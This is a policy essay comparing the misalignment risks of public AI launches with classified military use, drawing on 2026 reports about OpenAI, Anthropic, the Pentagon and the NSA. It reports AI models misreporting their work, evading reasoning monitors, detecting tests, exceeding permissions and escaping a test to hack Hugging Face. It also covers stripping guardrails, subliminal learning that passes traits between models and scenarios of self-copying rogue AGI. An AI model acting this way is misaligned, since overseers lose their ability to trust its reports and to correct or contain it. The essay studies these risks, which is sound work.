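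The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and advertised that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes OpenAI's own findings that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi argues that a similar score from a model that more often detects when it is being tested should worry people, because the score is weaker evidence of alignment.

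So OpenAI held back one model partly because of how it reported its work, then released another with a known weakness in the same area. OpenAI may not have lowered its standard, since GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. But the episode counts against both the view that companies launch whatever they have and the hope that a failed test leads to a long pause. Of the three cases, the 2025 cuts are the best evidence that competition reduces testing, though the evidence for them comes from unnamed sources. The company that dropped its pledge made its future caution depend on its rivals, while the shelved model shows that a company can hold back a release despite competition.

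### Many users and no recall

Haste matters more because public launches are large. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the new models simultaneously for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API that other companies use to build them into their own products. A misaligned model released this way can act through thousands of other companies' software, with whatever permissions those companies have given it. This raises (c), the chance of lasting harm.

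A company can still withdraw a public model if it runs on the company's own machines and customers only send it requests. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI both had to change models that were already public, after a version of GPT-4o flattered its users and Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Withdrawal stops the model, but it doesn't undo what the model has already done, and it may break products that other firms have built on it.

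Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for caution in July 2025, when he delayed the company's open model indefinitely for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in early August.

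Open weights weaken the main safety advantage of a public launch. Thousands of outsiders may spot a fault within hours, and the developer may fix it, but the fix reaches only people who choose to download it. The old copies keep running, so the chance that a fault goes uncorrected can stay high even when everybody knows about it.

### Aguirre on stripped guardrails

Aguirre's *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) builds a wider argument on this. Guardrails are the trained behaviours and rules that make a chatbot refuse, for example, to help design a bomb. On a company's own platform, users sometimes get round them with clever requests, but the company can close the gaps and ban people who abuse the service. With open weights, users control the training and can cheaply remove the guardrails with the same method that put them in. Someone did this to Meta's Llama 2 for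 about $200 in server fees, and "uncensored" versions appeared soon after each Llama release.

He concludes that any widely available AGI would soon exist without guardrails, because someone will want it to do things it refuses to do, if only for fun. It makes little difference whether a company publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or a capable enough system copies itself to outside computers.

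An AGI without guardrails would give criminals and terrorists expert help with nuclear physics, virology and hacking. Aguirre accepts that defenders could use it too, but replies that the United States and its allies already have good physicists and virologists, so wider access would mostly help their enemies. He thinks a rogue AGI would be worse. He compares it to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which people introduced to a place with few defences against it and could then hardly control. A released AGI could earn money, rent servers, copy itself, hire or persuade people to help it, and improve its own design.

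Aguirre describes a slow catastrophe. Companies and governments build AGI into everything while people argue about whether it should give medical advice or run a firm. Strange events follow, such as market shocks and hacks without a clear culprit. By the time the public demands action, no human institution has the power to change course. In this scenario, people lose control largely because they have come to depend on AGI. That dependence requires wide release, since a whole economy can't depend on a system kept in a guarded laboratory.

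The argument is strong on open weights and weaker on the launches described so far, most of which keep the weights on company machines. Aguirre says that platforms can repair their guardrails. His argument would apply to these launches if the weights were leaked or stolen, but it would then also apply to models that a company never launches. He doesn't recommend keeping AGI in-house either. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence altogether and building other kinds of AI instead. A later essay, *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it" to the people who build them. If that is right, it counts equally against a secure government project.

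### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner proposed such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AI companies and cloud providers might enter a joint venture with the government, on terms like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than being nationalised. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian products would come later, much as Boeing used what it learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner.

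His first reason is security. He thinks Chinese spies could easily steal a startup's weights. The startup's safety measures would then no longer matter, because everyone would be relying on the thief's precautions instead. Preventing theft would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, and he doubts a private company could manage these without the intelligence agencies.

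His next reason is commercial haste. A careful developer might want to spend part of its lead on safety, for instance by delaying a training run for three months after a worrying result. But AI companies have the usual startup incentives, and competition could push them all through the most dangerous period at full speed. If there were a single American project, no domestic rival would gain from the delay. Aschenbrenner doesn't think regulation could do the same job, which he compares to fighting a war, because the situation would change every week and the evidence would be ambiguous.

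He also wants what he calls a sane chain of command. Superintelligence would be a military power, and he finds it absurd to leave that to a chief executive or the board of a non-profit. He argues that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed when first tested. He notes that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. A related claim is that armed forces have long experience with dangerous equipment. They test it, train its users and record who ordered what, although this experience doesn't show how well they handle AI.

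A chain of command determines who may give orders. That is a good defence against misuse, including by a company's own leaders, but not against a system that departs from its orders. Equipment trials are more relevant to that danger, and they work for missiles partly because a missile can't detect a test and behave better during it. Some AI models may be able to, in which case military trials would have the same weakness as a company's.

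State rivalry also brings back the pressure to rush. Aschenbrenner wants the project to win a race against authoritarian powers, but he describes a scenario in which leaders with ambiguous safety results are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Hegseth's January memo on speed suggests that some officials would lean against the delay. A government project can lower (a) only if its leaders use their lead to go slower, and they may decide that their lead is too small.

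He also admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, only that startups would be worse. He says his main claim is a prediction that the government will step in, whether or not that is good. He doesn't want to repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. That would add a few overseers at the top, but not many people able to examine the system, which is what Kokotajlo thinks secret projects lack.

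In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones weren't. The companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't voted trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies had formed. Dubach calls the verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Others have developed Aschenbrenner's idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and concedes that a secure national project wouldn't be easy to set up.

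The Pentagon buys models from competing companies and wants them soon after their public release, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. The armed forces get any faults the companies left in a model by rushing to release it, and they use the model where few people can see.

### Which of these harms are misalignment

Much of the fear of wide release concerns misuse, in which a model does what its user wants, such as when a terrorist removes its guardrails and asks it for help with a virus. The uncensored Llama models, if anything, followed instructions more readily than the originals. Aguirre's evidence therefore shows how easily people can remove refusals, but not that doing so would lead to a rogue AGI. For that to happen, either the training that removes refusals would also have to damage whatever keeps the system's goals in line with human wishes, or the system must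 already have had bad goals that only the guardrails kept it from pursuing.

There is a better route from wide release to misalignment, through recklessness. Someone might give an unguarded system a harmless goal, such as making money, together with a bank account and no supervision. If the system then seizes other people's servers so that nobody can interrupt it, that is misalignment, even though a careless person made it possible. The number of people with access matters a great deal for this. Suppose each person with the weights has a chance *p* of letting a system loose in this way in a given year, and that they act independently. With *n* people, the chance that at least one does so is:

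1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is, for illustration, one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 2,000 for a secure project with 500 staff and about 63% for a million people. This is the best argument for giving few people access to a dangerous model, and it applies far more to open weights than to a hosted model, which its developer can monitor and shut off.

Running more copies of a model doesn't make it more likely to be misaligned, because if training has given the model the wrong goal, every copy has that goal. More copies do create more opportunities for the fault to cause harm, and they also give more people a chance to see it.

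Short testing is harder to classify, because companies test for both misuse and misalignment. Semafor's summary of the 2025 report mentions the fear that AI could make bioweapons easier to develop, which is a misuse risk. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on misalignment. If a company has only a week to test, spending more time on one problem leaves less for the other.

### If the model is already at work in-house

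OpenAI says it rolled Astra out to its own staff weeks before the launch. Postponing the launch wouldn't have removed the risk from that earlier internal use.

The most serious incident of 2026 happened in that earlier period. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to MacRumors (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. Reuters' Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI responded by pausing much of its model development for two weeks. A rule that only delayed launches would not have stopped the unreleased model.

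Launches may not be where the danger begins, but they can still add a good deal to it. A company has fewer employees than customers, knows who they are, and can quickly stop all of them from using a model. A model that would do no lasting harm inside a well-run company might do some once a million people, some of them careless, have connected it to their own accounts and systems. The fair comparison is between the extra risk from launching the model and the extra risk from using it in-house for longer, which depends heavily on what the company does with it. If employees use it to write marketing copy, delaying the launch adds little risk. If the model trains its successors, delay could add much more, which gives those who fear hidden use a strong argument.

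Safeguards can improve both before and after a launch, and OpenAI's August pause applied to in-house work. Aguirre and Aschenbrenner also want to intervene before launch. Aguirre would stop companies from building AGI that nobody can control, and Aschenbrenner would take AGI development away from them. Neither proposes only delaying launches, which would leave the same companies racing in private.

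## The case that both patterns use the same models and cannot be ranked apart

A third position is that nobody can rank public launches and classified use against each other, because both mostly use the same models. The US armed forces get their frontier models from companies that also sell to the public. If a company's training has taught a model to misreport its work, an accountant and an intelligence analyst may both get false reports from it, even though the two settings differ in access, safeguards and oversight.

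On this view, the chance that the system in use is misaligned (a) is about equal in both settings. Because both settings use the same model, they also share its faults. Suppose, for illustration, that any given model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the public and the armed forces used two unrelated models, there would be a 4% chance that both were misaligned and a 36% chance that at least one was. If they share a single model, both chances are 20%. In this example, sharing a model makes misalignment in at least one setting less likely, but makes misalignment in both five times as likely.

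### The same suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies are better known for chips or computing power than for models, so the armed forces are choosing among a handful of leading models. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). They cover networks that hold secret data and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), the most highly classified systems.

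Much of the military's work with these models runs through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, operated by the data company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which summarises a BBC investigation, Claude and other language models then helped identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for senior staff.

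A separate platform, GenAI.mil, handles sensitive but unclassified work such as planning, logistics and travel forms. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. All three names are also used for products anyone can try, but the models on GenAI.mil may differ from the public ones.

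### Claude and Claude Gov

The best public comparison of a commercial model with its government version comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the two versions of Claude differ, based on facts that neither side disputed.

Anthropic trains commercial Claude to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used separate models called Claude Gov. A monitor on these models scores prompts for risk but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's work was also looser, permitting offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic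 had no technical means of enforcing that policy and couldn't see what the armed forces asked the model to do.

Anthropic also can't alter or switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. To correct a fault, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. If a member of the public finds a fault in commercial Claude that Claude Gov shares, Anthropic can withdraw the commercial model or add a filter, but the classified copy keeps the fault until officials replace it. In this respect the classified copy resembles a model with open weights. Even if (a) is the same in both settings, (b), the chance that a fault goes uncorrected, may be quite different.

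Some agencies use the public version of a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But the case helps explain why governments ask for fewer safeguards, since a filter that stops a stranger from asking about a dangerous virus can also stop a government scientist.

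### Two limits in a contract

In autumn 2025, Anthropic was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

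Some of Anthropic's reasons concerned misalignment. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. He also warned that a surveillance system might threaten privacy by collecting more information about Americans than its user intended. His other reasons concerned misuse. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would apply even to a system that did exactly as it was told.

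On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the same company as essential to national security.

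Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies that needed to phase it out up to six months, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws.

The justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and its negotiator with Anthropic. In it, Michael warned of a "black box" that could contain hidden biases, which is close to describing misalignment. He also claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later dropped that claim. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. This concession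 strongly supports the view that the patterns can't be ranked. If Claude is unpredictable because of how companies build such models, replacing it with ChatGPT or Grok would leave the same kind of problem.

### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. That ruling covered the law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system.

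The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other law, which covers a wider range of suppliers, and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

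On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar decisions before. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under one law but not the other.

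Both majority judges had raised the problem of unpredictability at a hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her remark would apply equally to the models the Pentagon has bought instead.

The Pentagon, however, worried most about models refusing orders. A model that declines an order because its developer trained it to is working as intended. A buyer who selects for obedience would have little reason to suspect a model that secretly pursues some other goal, because that model might obey nearly every order. The ruling could also affect commercial models. If a company can lose military contracts because its training leads to refusals, it has a reason to train its models to refuse less, and it might find it cheaper to do this for all its customers than for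 one.

### Which model is the Pentagon using?

Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it. Having several suppliers makes it less likely that one fault affects everything at once, although models trained by similar methods may share some faults.

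On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to several people familiar with the matter, Claude was still in use the week before for intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. They also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless Claude remained in other systems after leaving Maven. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact. Palantir runs Maven, so he had good reason to present the change as smooth.

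If the models are this easy to swap, that suggests they are much alike. But the confusion over dates also shows one difference between public and classified use. Outsiders couldn't reliably tell which company's model was helping to plan a war, whereas a ChatGPT customer can usually see which model is answering.

OpenAI, one of the new suppliers, also says its Pentagon contracts rule out some uses, including mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits resemble the ones Anthropic lost its place for defending, and it isn't obvious how they fit with Hegseth's rule that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. Perhaps the Pentagon thinks they only describe what the law already forbids. If so, the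 practical limits on classified use depend on how officials interpret the law, and a supplier that can't see their prompts can't check whether they stay within those limits.

### Mythos, from Anthropic's staff to the NSA

Claude Mythos is an example of one model passing through several settings within a few months. Anthropic began using an early version in-house on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. By coincidence, Hegseth delivered his ultimatum the same day.

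Anthropic announced a restricted release of Mythos six weeks later, on 7 April. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The company withheld it from the public because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. It had briefed senior officials at several government agencies before anyone outside the company got access.

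The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic surveillance agency, was soon using Mythos too. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* attributes this to two sources who spoke to Axios in April, when about 40 organisations had access. Since Glasswing was a defensive project, an outsider could reasonably have assumed that the NSA was looking for flaws in American systems.

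By June the reported purpose had changed, and the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, though it wasn't clear whether they took part in live operations. The Pentagon's ban didn't apply to this work. These reports don't show that the model misbehaved or that the NSA broke Anthropic's terms, which already allowed Pentagon users to carry out offensive cyber operations. But the public learned about this use from unnamed sources, whereas Anthropic had announced the earlier one.

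Access widened over the same period, and by June 150 organisations in 15 countries had the model. Some of them reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic didn't publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed, so the number is better evidence of the model's speed than of how much safer the software became. By December, vetted security teams across the US public sector could use a later version, Mythos 5.2, through an Amazon cloud service for government work.

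Most classified use has followed a public launch, but the NSA used Mythos before the public could, so ordinary users had no chance to find its faults first. The Glasswing organisations did use it and may have noticed if it strayed from its task, but they had joined to find flaws in their own software, not in Mythos.

### From a delayed launch to a classified tool

What happened with Mythos could become common. A company finishes a model and finds it is very good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. It postpones the public launch and briefs the government, as a responsible developer probably should. Some officials then realise that their own agency wants the ability that worries the company. They ask for access, and the company has good reasons to agree, including patriotism, money and the wish to stay on good terms with its regulator. The agency starts using the model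 in secret while the public launch is still on hold.

No one in this sequence has to be reckless. The company's caution about public release gives the agency a capability that rivals and criminals can't buy, and every month of delay prolongs that advantage. Once the agency depends on the model, it has a reason to favour further delay.

Governments can also cause the delay. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that the US government put export controls on Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. The post uses both as examples in an argument against such delays and gives no dates or legal details, so it is weak evidence of what the government ordered. It also says that the export controls may have delayed Fable's in-house use, though not its development. The NSA's review under the June executive order is voluntary and couldn't block a launch by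 itself, so if the post is right about GPT-5.6, the government must have used some other power or persuaded OpenAI to agree. Any such limit didn't hold back frontier releases for long, since OpenAI was selling the more capable GPT-6 Astra by September.

The NSA both runs that review and reportedly uses Mythos to attack foreign networks. There is no public evidence that it has delayed a launch to keep a model for itself, but outsiders would have a hard time finding out if it had.

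These links between the two patterns support the case against ranking them, because a policy aimed at one can increase the other. In the first section's invented example, classified use was riskier than the public launch. Cancelling the launch would reduce the total risk if an agency was going to use the model anyway. If the cancellation led the agency to take up the model, it would increase the total by replacing the smaller risk with the larger one. The outcome depends on officials' plans, which are usually secret.

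The sequence can also be interrupted at several points. Astra went on sale two days after OpenAI confirmed its critical rating for hacking, which left an agency little time to get used to exclusive access. A company could also refuse to supply an agency before the public, although the way Anthropic was treated in February gives others a reason to hesitate. And the flaws that Glasswing's members found suggest that a delay can do some good in the meantime.

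### Why a shared model may not mean a shared risk

Sharing the same models doesn't by itself make the patterns impossible to rank. If (a) is equal, it cancels out of the comparison, and the ranking depends on (b) and (c), the chance of lasting harm once a fault has gone uncorrected. In the invented example, if both settings have the same (a) and (c), classified use is three and a half times as risky. To block a ranking, defenders of this position have to show that the remaining differences favor opposite rankings and that nobody knows which difference is larger. That argument relies on missing evidence, so better evidence could overturn it.

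It is also doubtful that (a) is equal, since military tuning or training on classified material can introduce faults or remove them. Training a model to persist in a military operation could make it more likely to exceed its permissions, as seems to have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public would never use the resulting version. The more a state adapts its copy, the less anyone can infer about that copy from a clean public record for the original.

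Weaker safeguards mostly affect the later factors. A monitor that can't intervene gives officials less chance to stop a harmful action, and permission to attack foreign networks gives a misaligned model more ways to do damage. But a military user has a supervisor, a security clearance and a defined task, while a member of the public may connect a model to a bank account and leave it running unattended.

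State versions can also lag behind public ones, which may make them safer. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window has few ways to cause lasting harm without a person's help, however misaligned it is. An older model has also been in public use longer, so people may already know its worst behaviors.

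The Pentagon wants to close this gap. On 27 October Michael ordered a study of what keeps commercial AI and cloud services off classified networks, including security approvals and buying rules. The study may take a year, according to MeriTalk, so some of the delays will probably last well into 2027. The delays don't affect every part of the government equally. The NSA was reportedly using a model the public couldn't buy to break into foreign networks, while the official on GenAI.mil had access to less than any paying Claude customer.

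## Where a misaligned system could do lasting harm

Two copies of a model with the same fault can differ enormously in how much harm they could do. A copy that can run commands, move money or edit the code that trains later models can do damage without a person acting on its answers. Therefore (c), the chance that an uncorrected fault leads to lasting harm, depends largely on what the model can access and whether people can undo what it did.

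| Setting | What a model may reach | Harm that could follow | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's research | Training code, training data, experiments, monitoring tools | Faults in later models | Usually, by retraining from an earlier copy, if staff know when the fault began and still control the systems |
| Military and intelligence networks | Secret intelligence, lists of possible targets, hacking tools | Wrongful deaths, damaged foreign networks, retaliation | Damaged machines often, deaths never |
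| Public products | Customers' accounts, code and records, and the customers themselves | Similar losses at many firms at once, leaked data, changed beliefs | Payments and files often, leaks hardly ever |

These are only tendencies. A research assistant that can't change anything is less dangerous than a shopping agent with a company credit card.

### Research inside an AI company

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure because they capture quantity rather than quality. The share also doesn't show how much of the code affects training, since a change to a billing page counts the same as a change to the training system.

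By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% or less early in the year. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without humans. Claude leads a task, which is level AL4, when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Like the figure for code, the 26% is self-reported, and Anthropic based it on internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders can't check.

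About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automated monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 21,000 blocked actions. Some were presumably honest mistakes or false alarms rather than misalignment, but the total gives an idea of how much a person would have to read to check the agents' work.

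Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is worth having. But it is probably a weaker check on misalignment than on bugs, because the Claude that reviews the code may share a fault with the Claude that wrote it.

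In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, a misaligned model doing this work would help design the methods for controlling models like itself.

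Most of the harm in this setting would be indirect. For example, a bad line of training code could introduce a fault into a later model that is more capable and has wider access.

### How a flaw could reach the next model

A model can influence its successor without touching the training code. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now write and filter training data for other models, label which answers are better and judge their outputs. If a model that grades answers slightly prefers overconfident ones, the model it grades will learn to be overconfident. This can happen by accident, but a scheming model could also pass on its goals deliberately, for example by slipping chosen examples into the training data.

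OpenAI has described a harmless fault that carried over to a later model. Mentions of "goblin" in its models' answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

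OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired the personality in March, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested it in the coding tool Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to limit them.

This case shows how a known fault can reach the next model simply because the two models' development overlaps, and how a company may then suppress the fault rather than remove it. People ran the training, so it isn't an example of a model building its successor. Goblins are also very easy to spot, whereas a slight tendency to overstate experimental results would be much harder to notice, and much more serious in a model that does research.

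### Subliminal learning

Filtering out suspicious words may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

In the design Feng and colleagues describe, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student" model, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists without giving it the instruction about owls. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

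Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model. According to the summary of the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), two models with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways. Under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher in general, even if the outputs are only numbers. A model with different starting weights would not reliably move in the same direction.

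Several papers from 2026 test how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think it is fragile. LoRA reduces the compute needed for training by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called rank. They found that the trait transferred best at middling ranks and did not transfer when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended heavily on context. One student model, trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction. Without an instruction, it mentioned them in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model.

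Feng and colleagues dispute the explanation. When they adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, the supposed peak at the middle ranks disappeared, and the smallest add-ons passed on the trait best. With about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with far more data, training all the weights passed on the trait too. That is a little worrying, because companies train their models on a lot of data.

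A shared base also turns out not to be strictly necessary, though without one the effect is usually tiny. Tang and colleagues worked with very small models, of around 160 million weights, and varied what teacher and student had in common. When the two started as the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and among those the median rise was 35.3 percentage points. When they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

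*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why traits pass only weakly between different models. It treats a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity, and researchers can bring out the trait by pushing the activity in that direction. Part of the direction is specific to each model, so numbers written by one model carry a weaker signal for another. Traits that researchers couldn't bring out this way, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, didn't pass on through the numbers either.

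The need for a shared base gives AI companies partial protection. A company that pre-trains a new model from scratch gives it a new base, which should greatly weaken this channel. But companies also train several versions from a single base, and a trait could pass easily among those. The owls and wolves are only stand-ins for misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies misaligned behaviour itself, passed from teacher to student through harmless-looking data under three training methods. It isn't clear how much of that behaviour would survive the long training of a frontier model, which learns from many sources besides its predecessor.

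A developer can normally undo this kind of harm by going back to a saved copy of its models and code from before the fault. That takes time and money, and someone has to know when the fault began. If nobody does, the developer may retrain with data or grading tools that the faulty model helped to make. The harm becomes permanent if a later model gets beyond anyone's control before people trace the fault to its source.

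### Classified networks

The best-known evidence of what a model could do on classified networks is a test, but accounts of it conflict. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the country's classified systems within hours. SecurityWeek reported that his source was General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

A US official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, saying that intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on their own systems through Project Glasswing and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. According to SecurityWeek, the official said in a correction that this doesn't mean the model could exploit them as quickly. In *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) adds that nobody claims the exercise compromised a real system, and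 that the account comes from a single unnamed official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The difference between the accounts matters because, to exploit a flaw, an attacker has to write code that works against it, get past other defences and reach something valuable without setting off an alarm. The official's account is more precise than Warner's and claims less, so it is safer to rely on. It leaves open whether Mythos could have exploited the flaws with more time.

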